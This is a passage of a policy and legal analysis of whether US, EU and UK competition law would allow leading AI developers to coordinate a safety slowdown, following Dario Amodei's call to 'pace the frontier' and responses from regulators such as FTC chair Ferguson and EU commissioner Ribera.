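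By "pacing" he meant improving models slowly enough for developers to make them safe and for outsiders to confirm it, not stopping training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior by studying them. He believed that even an extra year or two of research with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

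His plan would first give outside evaluators the kind of access to a developer's work that its employees have. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other leading developers. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

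Amodei wanted the waiver for the agreement among developers. He wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support." Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, says he asked Washington to mediate or narrowly permit safety talks between competitors. The plan therefore needs government help with the two riskiest of the four kinds of safety cooperation, which are common standards and a slowdown agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI had already tested each other's models without a waiver.

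An official who mediates talks between the companies can steer the conversation away from prices and launch dates, but if the companies then agree to hold back their models, the official's presence doesn't make the agreement lawful. A promise by the FTC and the Justice Department not to sue would give the companies more protection, but only an exemption from Congress would protect them from federal antitrust suits by anyone else.

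Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill at one point earlier in the year. Lawmakers treat that bill as must-pass, so it attracts measures that might fail on their own.

### Why the developers would need a promise

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the three developers A, B and C might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But if B and C race, A loses customers by slowing down, and if they slow down, A can win customers by racing. A therefore races in either case. B and C reason the same way, so all three end up racing. They could avoid this by making an enforceable agreement to slow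 down, but that is the kind of agreement antitrust law is most likely to forbid.

One market leader has come fairly close to making such a promise in public. An article in Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis of security questions, quotes the company as saying that it would expect to slow or temporarily stop its work if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. The article describes a coordinated pause as the clearest example of how legal uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety. A company may announce its own plans, but if a competitor responds by pausing too and letting the first company check, a court might find an unspoken agreement between them.

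Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That reassurance solves the dilemma, but an antitrust enforcer would object to it, as the FTC had objected to the same kind of reassurance in its case against the advertising agencies.

The essay also contains an argument that an enforcer could use against the waiver. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to make AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In a follow-up essay in November, he wrote that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If competition improves safety like this, a common standard could remove a developer's reason to exceed it. Ferguson had made nearly the same point about brand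 safety. Amodei's answer would be that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom, and that the race to the top can't keep up now that AI helps to build AI. Both effects could easily be real, but neither Amodei nor Ferguson offered a measurement of which is larger.

### OpenAI's view that it needed no waiver

OpenAI read the law differently and did not think it needed a waiver, but it was not opposed to slowing down. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, both responded favorably to Amodei's plan.

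OpenAI's position is sound for much of the plan. Its pause in July was its own decision, so section 1 did not apply. It can let outside evaluators in without asking a competitor, and it can lobby for regulation together with Anthropic. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks the waiver debate has made existing law look stricter than it is, though he says the routes already open to developers differ in how much protection and oversight they provide. But existing law gives very little protection to leading developers who promise one another to limit their progress. If OpenAI meant that it could safely join such an agreement, its view is hard to reconcile with *Professional Engineers*. The two companies may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind.

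Whatever OpenAI meant, its position made Anthropic's request harder to grant. The usual argument for an antitrust exemption is that the law prevents companies from doing something useful. Officials can reasonably doubt that an exemption is needed when one of the largest developers says it can manage without one.

Officials could also offer something smaller than a waiver. In March 2026, an article in Lawfare proposed that the FTC and the Justice Department announce in updated guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies could do this without Congress. Such guidance would probably be enough for joint research, but a slowdown agreement could easily fail under the rule of reason too.

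### Ferguson at Georgetown

Ferguson spoke on September 15 at an event at Georgetown University in Washington. Godoy (2026) reported his remarks for Reuters in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies come to Washington and ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time. He argued that they are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that if they also want an exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious".

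Ferguson's description fits Anthropic, though he did not name the company. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing of AI models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The three-step plan in the September essay then included both required evaluators and a request for help with antitrust law.

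Ferguson only outlined his reasoning, but an example can fill it in. Suppose A, B and C agree to hold back their best models. In an open market, a newcomer, D, could undermine the agreement by releasing a better model and taking their customers. Now suppose the government also requires every developer to pass tests that cost tens of millions of dollars, which A, B and C can afford but D can't. The exemption protects the three from lawsuits over their agreement, while the testing requirement keeps D out of the market. Each measure is worth more to them with the other in place, so an enforcer might worry more about the two requests together than about either alone.

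He had already made this argument about regulation in his 2025 speech in Edinburgh. At Georgetown he extended it to companies that want permission to cooperate.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes Ferguson as casting doubt on the companies' sincerity. Even if Amodei is sincere, that would not make a slowdown agreement lawful. The steel company in *Allied Tube* was partly sincere, and the jury still found it liable. An insincere company can also ask for something that is a good idea. Whether Congress should grant an exemption depends on how dangerous AI is and how well a slowdown would work, neither of which Ferguson discussed.

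Ferguson attached two caveats. The first was that he was giving his personal opinion, but he had cast the only vote for the advertising complaint in April, so his personal opinions are a good guide to what the FTC will do. The second was that President Trump would set the federal government's AI policy. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision had left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. If Trump decided that the leading developers should be allowed to coordinate, Ferguson would be poorly placed to resist, and companies could then infer little about enforcement from his stated concern.

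### The competition he had called "pretty ferocious"

A month before Georgetown, Ferguson discussed AI with a CNBC journalist at the Technology Policy Institute's forum in Aspen. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. He was more worried about chips, power and construction, where existing monopolies might squeeze the developers or a company might buy control of something they all need.

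The two remarks are consistent. Ferguson's evidence of healthy competition was the speed at which companies released new models, and a slowdown agreement would deliberately reduce that speed. The danger he saw in August lay outside the market for models, so until Amodei's request he had little reason to think of the developers as a group that might act against the public. Amodei wanted to change the market's rules because of the same race that Ferguson took as a sign that the market was working.

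When asked in Aspen whether four or five major developers were enough, Ferguson declined to give a number. He said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, which he thought was a good sign regardless of how many companies remained. This helps explain his remarks at Georgetown about barriers to entry. If newcomers can build good models more and more cheaply, established developers have reason to fear them, and costly regulation might be one of the few ways to keep them out.

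Apart from the legal issues, falling costs also make a slowdown agreement less effective. If D can soon build what A, B and C are holding back, their agreement will delay it only briefly unless it also binds D. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have a safety reason to want rules that cover everyone at the frontier, but to an outsider it looks exactly like the reason a cartel would have.

### How far Ferguson's argument reaches

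Ferguson objected to a combination, so it matters what happens when a company asks for only part of it.

If Anthropic sought a waiver and no regulation at all, Ferguson's reasoning about barriers to entry would not apply, since D could still release whatever it liked. He would surely still object, because customers would lose the better models that the three developers had agreed to hold back. But that objection applies to any agreement to limit output and does not depend on what the companies secretly want. The waiver would also do less for safety, since the most reckless developer could stay out.

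If a company sought regulation without a waiver, Ferguson would still suspect it of trying to burden its competitors. But companies may lawfully lobby for a rule and then obey it, so his complaint would be about policy. Whether the rules were a barrier to entry would depend on whether they applied to small companies and how much compliance would cost them.

Information sharing is even further from Ferguson's concern. If A warns B and C about a dangerous flaw, D is no worse off unless the three keep the warning from D. Ferguson spoke of "an antitrust exemption" without saying how large, so his words, taken literally, would still cover a company that supported mandatory testing and also wanted a small exemption for exchanging such warnings, though his reasons would not. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to drop one of the two requests. That would be a pity, because the senators' narrow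 exemption and a testing law could each be useful without protecting the company from competition.

Common safety standards are the hardest to classify. If A, B and C write a standard and then ask the government to make it compulsory, they are doing more or less what Ferguson described, even if they never mention a slowdown. He would have much less to object to if independent experts wrote the standard and it applied only to the most capable models.

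### The reply from Anthropic's side

An August 2026 post on X, apparently by Amodei and archived by The Code, contains the best answer to the charge about barriers to entry, though it predates the Georgetown remarks. It says that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies while helping smaller ones. It cites SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported and that, according to the post, completely exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. It also says that Anthropic has argued for stricter tests for the most advanced models than for those behind them. On the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which more than a thousand people at AI companies had asked for a way to control the pace of development, the post says that Anthropic would prefer limits that apply only to the very best models and not to anyone catching up.

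This is a serious answer because Ferguson's argument depends on the rules hurting D more than they hurt A, B and C. Here they would hurt the leaders more, since D could catch up while the leaders waited, which ordinary cartels do not usually allow.

One remaining weakness is that a limit at the top lets D catch up with the leaders but never pass them. A market leader has most to fear from a newcomer with a better product, which a shared ceiling rules out. The leaders would face more competition from equals, which should push prices down, but less risk of becoming obsolete. It is hard to say whether they would gain or lose overall, and the answer would depend on how long the ceiling lasted and how quickly it rose.

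The other weakness is that the post describes only Anthropic's preferences, and the other leading developers might want different limits if Congress allowed them to negotiate together. Lawmakers could write the condition into the exemption, so that it covered agreements to restrain the signatories' own most capable models but not anything that restrained a company outside the agreement. The exemption would also need to exclude agreements on prices. These terms would address most of Ferguson's concerns about newcomers, but not the loss to customers.

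Karpf, who often criticizes essays by technology executives, grants that Amodei is probably sincere but opposes the plan. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which he takes as a sign that its commercial ambitions come first. He also doubts the evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. The evaluators seem to him more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed, because they depend on a company's goodwill and could earn several times as much by joining it.

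That criticism matters for antitrust as well as safety. An outside evaluator could make cooperation less risky by checking each company's models without sharing its plans with the others, much as the 2000 guidelines recommended sending sensitive information through an independent third party. But if the evaluator had staff inside A, B and C and was not really independent, the three companies could learn one another's release schedules through it.

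Former FTC chair Lina Khan drew a different conclusion from the dispute. According to Karpf, she pointed out that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Although she and the current chair disagree about a good deal, both favored alternatives to the requested cooperation.

### "Moat-digging" and the Justice Department

In October the administration's language became harsher. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, it described the companies' request with business slang for building defenses against competitors. Law360 reported that AI companies had by then approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is a larger request than the permission to talk that Constantin had described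 in September or the exemption the senators had secured.

The headline attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to the administration, not to a particular official or agency, so it is safer to read it as evidence of the government's general attitude than as a position of the FTC or the Antitrust Division. The phrase goes a little further than Ferguson did, because it describes the request for an exemption itself. He said that regulation would be the barrier and that an exemption on top of it made him suspicious. An agreement among the leaders to move more slowly does not keep anyone out, and if anything it gives outsiders a chance. To keep competitors out, the leaders would need matching regulation, or an exemption broad enough to let them act against companies that refused to join, for instance by jointly denying them computing power.

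The Justice Department's position is less clear. Omeed Assefi, who became acting head of its Antitrust Division in February, had spoken warmly of collaborations that promote competition. No public statement from the Division about the waiver is widely known, unless the October remark came from it. In September a senior US official had been milder, saying only that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations. The two remarks are compatible, because the September one concerned safety cooperation in general, much of which is harmless, while the October one concerned a broad exemption for a slowdown.

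### What the White House and the Treasury were discussing

Other people close to the president were arguing with AI companies at the same time, but their remarks were not antitrust policy. In August, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued publicly with Amodei about regulation. Sacks said that a new agency to approve AI models would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licenses. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought it would create long queues and handicap the US against China. Sacks was objecting to government licensing, which is a separate question from whether companies may agree among themselves to wait. Given his worry about delay, he would be unlikely to welcome that either.

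Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was discussing who pays when an AI system injures someone. That is a separate issue from antitrust, because a company can be liable for a dangerous model without ever having spoken to a competitor.

Trump signed a safety accord on "super intelligence" with six AI companies at the White House on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These commitments raise few antitrust problems because each company can adopt controls and audits on its own. Ferguson had said that AI policy was for the president to set, so the accord is probably the closest thing to a presidential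 answer to Amodei. Basu's summary suggests that it does little to encourage companies to coordinate a slowdown.

The FTC was apparently less satisfied with self-regulation. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reported on September 30 that the agency had opened a sweeping investigation into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI, citing a senior agency official who spoke anonymously. The investigation is also separate from the waiver, and would most naturally use the FTC's power to protect consumers from deception. Ferguson had said in Aspen that his agency's AI cases focused on companies whose marketing promised more than their products delivered, and a developer that advertised safety measures it did not follow would fit that description. Still, the FTC could come across messages between competitors during such an investigation,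 and a lawyer at either company would have considered that before approving another meeting about pacing.

### From a waiver to legislation

In November Amodei returned to the subject. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five elements:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
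- pacing the frontier of AI

An antitrust exemption is not one of the five. The middle step of his plan also changed. In September, companies were to coordinate with the government's support. In November, he summarized the step as democratic governments and industry working together "to govern the pace of AI". This small change in wording moves the plan from a contract among developers toward a pause required by law, the safest of the four designs Felstead compared. The Supreme Court told the engineers to make roughly the same shift in 1978.

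A statute would not satisfy Ferguson, who dislikes companies asking for rules almost as much as he dislikes the combination. But Congress, rather than the companies, would set the speed limit. Lawmakers could hear from D as well as from A, B and C, and voters could remove the lawmakers responsible. Khan's worry about a handful of companies choosing what the public may have would be much weaker, provided the companies did not write the law themselves.

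The leading developers might still prefer to settle the limits among themselves. Suppose A, B and C agreed not to release any model past a certain level of ability until its developer had shown adequate safeguards. They might define that level by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

If the limit ever delayed a model, this would be a slowdown agreement. A numerical limit might help in court, since it leaves the companies less room to favor themselves than a vague test of danger would. But the choice of measure would greatly affect competition, because models built in different ways might have the same perplexity but very different abilities. The three companies could avoid most of the antitrust risk by asking the government to impose the limit instead.

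## The European Commission: from competition warnings to talks on a slower pace

Four days after Amodei asked Washington for permission to coordinate, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to bring AI developers together to talk about slowing down. The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces competition law, and it can fine a company up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide sales for an illegal agreement. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner who leads the competition work, took over from Margrethe Vestager in late 2024. Both spoke often about AI, but mostly about large technology companies shutting out smaller ones.

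### Vestager's speeches and the 2024 policy brief

On February 19, 2024, Vestager gave a speech in Brussels, published by the European Commission as *Making Artificial Intelligence Available to All* (2024) and subtitled "How to avoid Big Tech's monopoly on AI?" She spoke of the need to "strike the right balance" on AI and to shape the markets that large language models were creating. Like Khan and Kanter in 2023, she discussed monopoly rather than cooperation between rivals.

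Another speech from that year, which the European Commission published and which was apparently also by Vestager, went beyond competition. The speaker said that the dominance of large platforms was challenging democracy, general-purpose AI was challenging humanity, and the global race for key technologies was challenging Europe's economic security. In response, the speaker wanted more democracies to help govern technology. The speaker worried about the race for economic reasons, not because it might make AI less safe.

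In June 2024, Vestager said the Commission would ask Microsoft and OpenAI about exclusivity clauses in their partnership and would look at Google's arrangement to install a small AI model on Samsung phones. In both cases, one company supplied or distributed what the other made. The Commission wanted to know whether these deals kept other developers from reaching customers.

In September 2024 the Commission's competition department published a policy brief, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, on what staff had learned from comments they requested from companies and researchers that January. It covered the same concerns about key inputs and investments in startups as the joint statement Vestager had signed in July 2024. The brief contained no method for developers to judge a safety agreement with a rival. As a staff paper, it did not commit the Commission to anything.

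### Ribera and the power of a few companies

During a visit to New York, apparently in late 2025, Ribera defended the EU's AI rules against Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who thought they went too far. The CADE Project's *European competition chief says she does not support ‘stop-the-clock’ moves* reports that she opposed delaying the rules and warned against "rolling back on what we have achieved". As an example of what the rules had to deal with, she cited the harm to publishers and creators when AI summaries draw on their work without credit. In a speech on December 9, 2025, excerpted by the European Commission, she said it was her duty to enforce competition law "even in times of weaponisation of trade".

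She visited the US again in March 2026. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, she saw a "worrying trend" of power concentrating in fewer companies and thought it put free speech and civil rights at risk. Khan had raised much the same concern at the Chicago conference, and both concerns count against a slowdown agreement for the same reason.

In two speeches that year, Ribera touched on whether competition law can accommodate other public goals. In Berlin on March 12, she said that enforcement can complement political priorities but that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". Choosing between faster AI and safer AI is such a trade-off, so on her view the developers should take it to lawmakers. In Brussels on June 17, she sounded more flexible. She wanted to modernize competition policy, "challenge old assumptions", and connect it to Europe's wider problems, which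 she listed as innovation, resilience, energy security and technological sovereignty. AI safety might count as resilience, but a joint delay is hard to reconcile with innovation. The rest of her speech, as MLex (2026) reported it, was about making sure that new companies can challenge established ones and that "yesterday's market power does not determine tomorrow's technological winners".

Her enforcement followed the same priorities. Until January 2026, Meta let outside AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller Luzia talk to people on WhatsApp, as it lets travel agents and other businesses do. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) announced on June 9 that the Commission had ordered Meta to restore free access. The order is an interim measure, which the Commission issues before finishing a case when waiting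 could seriously and irreparably damage competition.

Like supporters of a slowdown, Ribera accepts that officials sometimes have to act before the harm is complete, at least when the harm is to competition. But her remedy is an order from a public authority, and the company that receives it can't negotiate the terms with its rivals.

### Three speeches in four days

Ribera spoke in Madrid on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay. An interviewer asked whether the EU should change its technology rules to avoid conflict with the United States. RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reports that she said Europe should keep them because it had adopted them in line with its own sovereignty, values and principles. She was open to talks with other countries but did not think Europe should give way just because a different rule suited someone else.

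She also found the companies' warnings about their own technology "absolutely worrying" and argued for regulation, according to Vélez (2026) in *Teresa Ribera considera “absolutamente preocupantes” los avisos de los gigantes*. She hoped regulation would help officials quickly spot where problems could arise, laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reports. According to RTP, she wanted it to be transparent and safe, hold developers responsible for their tools, prevent concentrations of power, and rest on competitive markets.

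That last condition is a problem for a slowdown agreement. Ribera wanted both safety rules and competition, and said it was hard to find another moment in history when so much economic power had been in so few hands. She took the companies' alarm seriously and concluded that public authorities should control them more closely. Nothing in the accounts of the event suggests that she wanted the companies to have more freedom to control one another.

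In her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament in Strasbourg on September 16, von der Leyen promised that the EU would arrange a discussion with the major AI developers on how public authorities can "support the industry's efforts to pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). Her reason was that the companies' chief executives had said it was time to slow down on AI that improves itself. If the people building the technology thought so, she said, "then we should be too". She also pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, 2026, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*).

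Von der Leyen took the chief executives' request as expert testimony, whereas Ferguson had become suspicious after hearing the same executives the day before. Their warning deserves some credence because they profit from the product they warn against, but leading companies can also profit from a delay. The executives also did not all agree. Stanciuc notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued on September 15 that competition already gives developers a reason to build safely.

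Von der Leyen heads the Commission, but she was not speaking as its competition enforcer. The address sets out political priorities for the year, and the reported passage does not mention competition law. Her position still matters because the commissioners adopt major competition decisions together and she chairs their meetings. She would have a vote if Ribera proposed fining AI developers over a joint delay, and it would be awkward to fine companies for doing what she had publicly encouraged. The Commission could still fine them, though, and she had promised only a conversation.

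"Support" is also ambiguous. The Commission could host the talks, tell the developers which agreements it would tolerate, or require slower development itself. Stanciuc points out that the Commission already has enforcement powers over the same models. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, it can ask the developer of a model that poses serious risks to reduce them, and it can restrict the model or take it off the European market. Support through the Commission's own requirements would raise the fewest problems under Article 101, because it needs no agreement between rivals.

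The next day, September 17, Ribera gave a speech on AI to antitrust lawyers and officials at the Fordham Competition Law Institute's annual conference in New York. In the European Commission's extract, she said that antitrust enforcement can come too late in fast-moving digital markets, which therefore need rules in advance. Her example was the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms may treat other businesses. Law360 summed up her view in its headline by saying that competition in AI "mitigates risk". Zuckerberg had said something similar two days earlier.

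If competition reduces risk, an agreement to compete less needs a very good justification. Ribera may have been thinking of the risk of dependence on a few companies, and competition is an obvious remedy for that. It is much less clear whether competition also reduces the risk that a developer loses control of a model.

Directly after her, the conference program lists Stanley Woodward, the US associate attorney general, who outranks the head of the Antitrust Division. He was therefore probably the senior US official who wanted to hear more about safety collaborations. The Fordham Competition Law Institute's *53rd Annual Conference on International Antitrust Law and Policy* also scheduled a panel on whether collaborations between competitors are cartels "for an Algorithmic Age". Anthony Whelan, the Commission's top competition civil servant, was on a different panel, about monopolies.

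### What came of the invitation

Von der Leyen gave no date for the discussion and named no companies. No public account of it appears to have come out by early December 2026, so it may not have taken place. Officials could have met the companies privately, as they often do, but the promise was public, so the Commission would have had good reason to announce the discussion.

Members of the European Parliament were divided from the start. The day after the speech, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported skeptics' point that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe. That limits what the EU can do about how fast a model is trained in California. It also gives European governments a mixed motive for supporting a slowdown, because a delay by the leading American companies would let European developers catch up. EU leaders who discussed AI in Dublin in November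 wanted both to strengthen Europe's AI industry and to deal with the risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

Neither Ribera nor her department appears to have explained in public how Article 101 would apply to the talks or to any agreement that resulted. On December 1, *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) described regulators on both sides of the Atlantic as investigating the monopolization of key parts of the AI industry, the same concern Vestager had started with almost three years earlier. Developers who want to know what the Commission would do about a slowdown therefore have to look at how it has treated other industries.

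### The carmakers who agreed not to clean too well

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement about diesel exhaust. Volkswagen's subsidiaries Audi and Porsche also took part, as did Daimler, which avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. A car can remove most of them by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. More fluid cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills, so manufacturers have a reason to use less. From 2009 to 2014, engineers from the companies met regularly and reached an understanding on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information about these plans. Each manufacturer then knew that no rival would make its cars look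 bad by selling noticeably cleaner ones.

The companies had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required, and the Commission objected to their agreement not to compete in doing so. Meeting the legal limit did not excuse the agreement. The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or division of customers, so it reduced the fines somewhat.

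The closest parallel in AI is an agreement to do too little for safety. Suppose the law requires two weeks of testing before release, and companies A, B and C could each test for six but agree that two are enough. None of them would then have to fear a rival advertising a safer model. The Commission would have a strong case against them, which safety advocates should welcome.

Unlike the carmakers, who withheld something that would have protected the public, developers who agreed to slow down would be withholding something they consider dangerous. But Article 101 covers agreements that limit technical development whatever the motive, and the 2021 decision showed that the Commission doesn't only pursue cartels that raise prices. The Commission classed the carmakers' agreement as a restriction "by object", which means one so likely to harm competition that the Commission needn't prove its effects.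 An explicit promise by three leading developers to hold back their best models would be a clearer limit on technical development than the carmakers' understanding about tank sizes.

The Commission also told the carmakers that they had been allowed to agree on a standard opening for filling the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop software to control the dose. For AI developers, the equivalents would be a common format for reporting incidents, agreed methods for measuring a danger, and shared testing software. Vestager described the case as legitimate technical cooperation that had gone wrong. The engineers did have good reasons to meet, but the Commission fined their companies for agreeing how good each company's product would be.

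### The 2023 guidelines and the washing machines

The Commission's June 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors) include a chapter on "sustainability agreements", through which competitors pursue goals such as cutting pollution, protecting human rights or improving animal welfare. The list of goals is open-ended and doesn't mention AI safety, though a developer could argue that preventing attacks on power grids or water supplies falls under the goal of resilient infrastructure.

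The most useful part for AI developers covers common standards. The Commission considers a sustainability standard unlikely to harm competition if it meets six conditions. Any interested competitor can help write it, and companies that stay out don't have to follow it. Members can go further than the standard requires. They exchange no more sensitive information than they need to, and outsiders can use the result on fair terms. Finally, either the standard does not significantly raise prices or lower quality, or the members together have no more than 20 percent of the market.

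A common test for dangerous capabilities could meet these conditions fairly easily if D can join the discussion and use the test. The carmakers lacked the freedom to go further that the conditions require. A promise not to release a model until it passes would have more trouble meeting them, because A, B and C together have far more than 20 percent of the market and customers would have to wait for better products. An agreement that fails a condition loses the presumption in its favor, and the companies have to defend it in detail, but it is not automatically illegal.

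The European Commission's competition guidelines have a chapter on technical standards of every kind, which says that these normally don't restrict competition if the procedure is open and transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access is fair. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, is slightly too pessimistic in saying that the only soft safe harbor the EU has written for standards between competitors covers sustainability, which the guidelines treat in a separate chapter. An AI safety standard could qualify under the technical standards chapter without anyone having to argue that it is about sustainability.

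The Commission has occasionally let rivals agree to stop selling a product. In a decision published in 2000, it exempted an agreement by nearly all of Europe's washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission calculated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, who would also get their money back through lower electricity bills. On its face, the agreement restricted output for the public good.

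### A six-month delay under European law

Suppose again that A, B and C agree not to release a more capable model for six months. After the car decision, they should expect the Commission to treat this as a restriction by object. To defend the agreement, they would have to prove that it met all four conditions of Article 101(3).

The developers must first show that the delay brings a real benefit. Under the guidelines, benefits must be concrete and verifiable. This is easier to show for a washing machine, whose electricity use anyone can measure, than for a delay meant to prevent a disaster that might not have happened anyway.

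Consumers must then receive a fair share of the benefits, and here European law is more generous than American law. The guidelines allow companies to count benefits to society, such as cleaner air, but only the part that reaches the customers harmed by the agreement. Suppose a delay deprives those customers of services worth €100 million but removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would do €1 trillion of damage, an expected benefit of €1 billion. If the customers would have suffered a fifth of the damage, €200 million of the benefit counts and the delay passes the test. If they would have suffered a twentieth, only €50 million counts and it fails. Even with the one-fifth share, it fails if the chance of disaster was one in ten thousand, and nobody knows how to tell these two probabilities apart.

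Because so many people use AI, its customers overlap with its potential victims more than in most industries, which helps the developers.

The developers must also show that no milder restriction would be enough. The washing machine manufacturers each gave up a few old models and went on improving the rest, while A, B and C would be giving up their newest. The Commission could ask why they didn't delay only the models that failed a test, and why they needed an agreement when the AI Act already gives the Commission power over dangerous models. Under the guidelines, agreements to achieve what the law already requires of each company are hard to justify unless cooperation gets there faster or more cheaply.

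The remaining condition is that competition survives. Under the guidelines, an agreement might meet this condition even if the leading developers all stop releasing new models. Companies can agree not to compete on one thing if they still compete seriously on another important one, and A, B and C could go on competing on price, reliability and service with the models they already sell. A temporary loss of competition can also be acceptable if competition recovers fully afterwards, so a delay with a fixed end has a better chance than an open-ended promise to go slowly. In AI, though, the market could look quite different after a six-month delay.

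EU competition law could in principle allow a delay if it were short, applied only to models that failed an independent test, and left companies to compete on everything else. Trying one without asking the Commission first would still be very risky. A general limit on the rate of progress, such as the one Amodei proposed, would probably not be allowed.

Encouragement from von der Leyen would not change this analysis much. In 2002, Ireland's ten main beef processors agreed to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter, following a plan that a government task force had recommended. Some would close, and the others would pay them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the agreement restricted competition by its object, even though its aim was to rescue an industry in trouble. Under the 2023 guidelines, companies also remain responsible for an agreement that public authorities merely encouraged.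 They escape Article 101 only if the law required them to act as they did.

### Whom the developers could ask

Amodei addressed his request to Washington, but an American waiver would not protect companies from EU competition law. That law applies to agreements made abroad if companies carry them out in the EU or if the effects there are foreseeable and substantial. A, B and C sell to millions of Europeans, so it would apply to a delay they agreed in San Francisco.

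Constantin argues that Europe has no waiver to grant and that nobody had asked for one. Until 2004, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and receive an individual exemption, as the washing machine manufacturers did. The EU then abolished that system, and companies must now judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions.

The Commission can still give companies some assurance. It gives informal guidance on new questions, and the 2023 guidelines encourage companies to ask for it on sustainability. In April 2020 it sent a letter to Medicines for Europe, a trade association, accepting that drug manufacturers could temporarily coordinate production to prevent shortages of medicines for Covid patients. The Commission can also declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, when the EU's public interest requires it, though it has never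 used this power.

The medicines letter is encouraging for AI developers because the Commission acted within weeks in an emergency. But the drug manufacturers wanted to supply more of a product that patients urgently needed, while AI developers would be asking to supply less. The Commission has also been revising the regulation that abolished individual exemptions, partly to keep up with digitalization. A developer that wanted a formal way to get a safety agreement approved could ask for one during that revision, through the EU's ordinary legislative process.

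## The UK Competition and Markets Authority

British competition law follows Article 101 so closely that a slowdown agreement would face nearly the same test in the UK as in the EU. But the CMA has written about AI safety more directly than the other enforcers have, and its guidance on environmental agreements explains in detail when rivals may cooperate for the public good.

### The welcome of September 2023

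In March 2023 the British government asked its regulators to support AI in line with five principles, the first of which was "safety, security and robustness". The CMA began a review of foundation models in May. Its report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), published on September 18, drew on talks with more than 70 developers, business users, academics and other groups. The CMA confined the review to competition and consumer protection and left safety mostly to the government and other regulators.

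The CMA described what the developers were doing about safety, including their promise to the White House to share information on managing risks. It also described the Frontier Model Forum, which was then less than two months old. "We welcome industry action to ensure that FMs [foundation models] are safe," it wrote.

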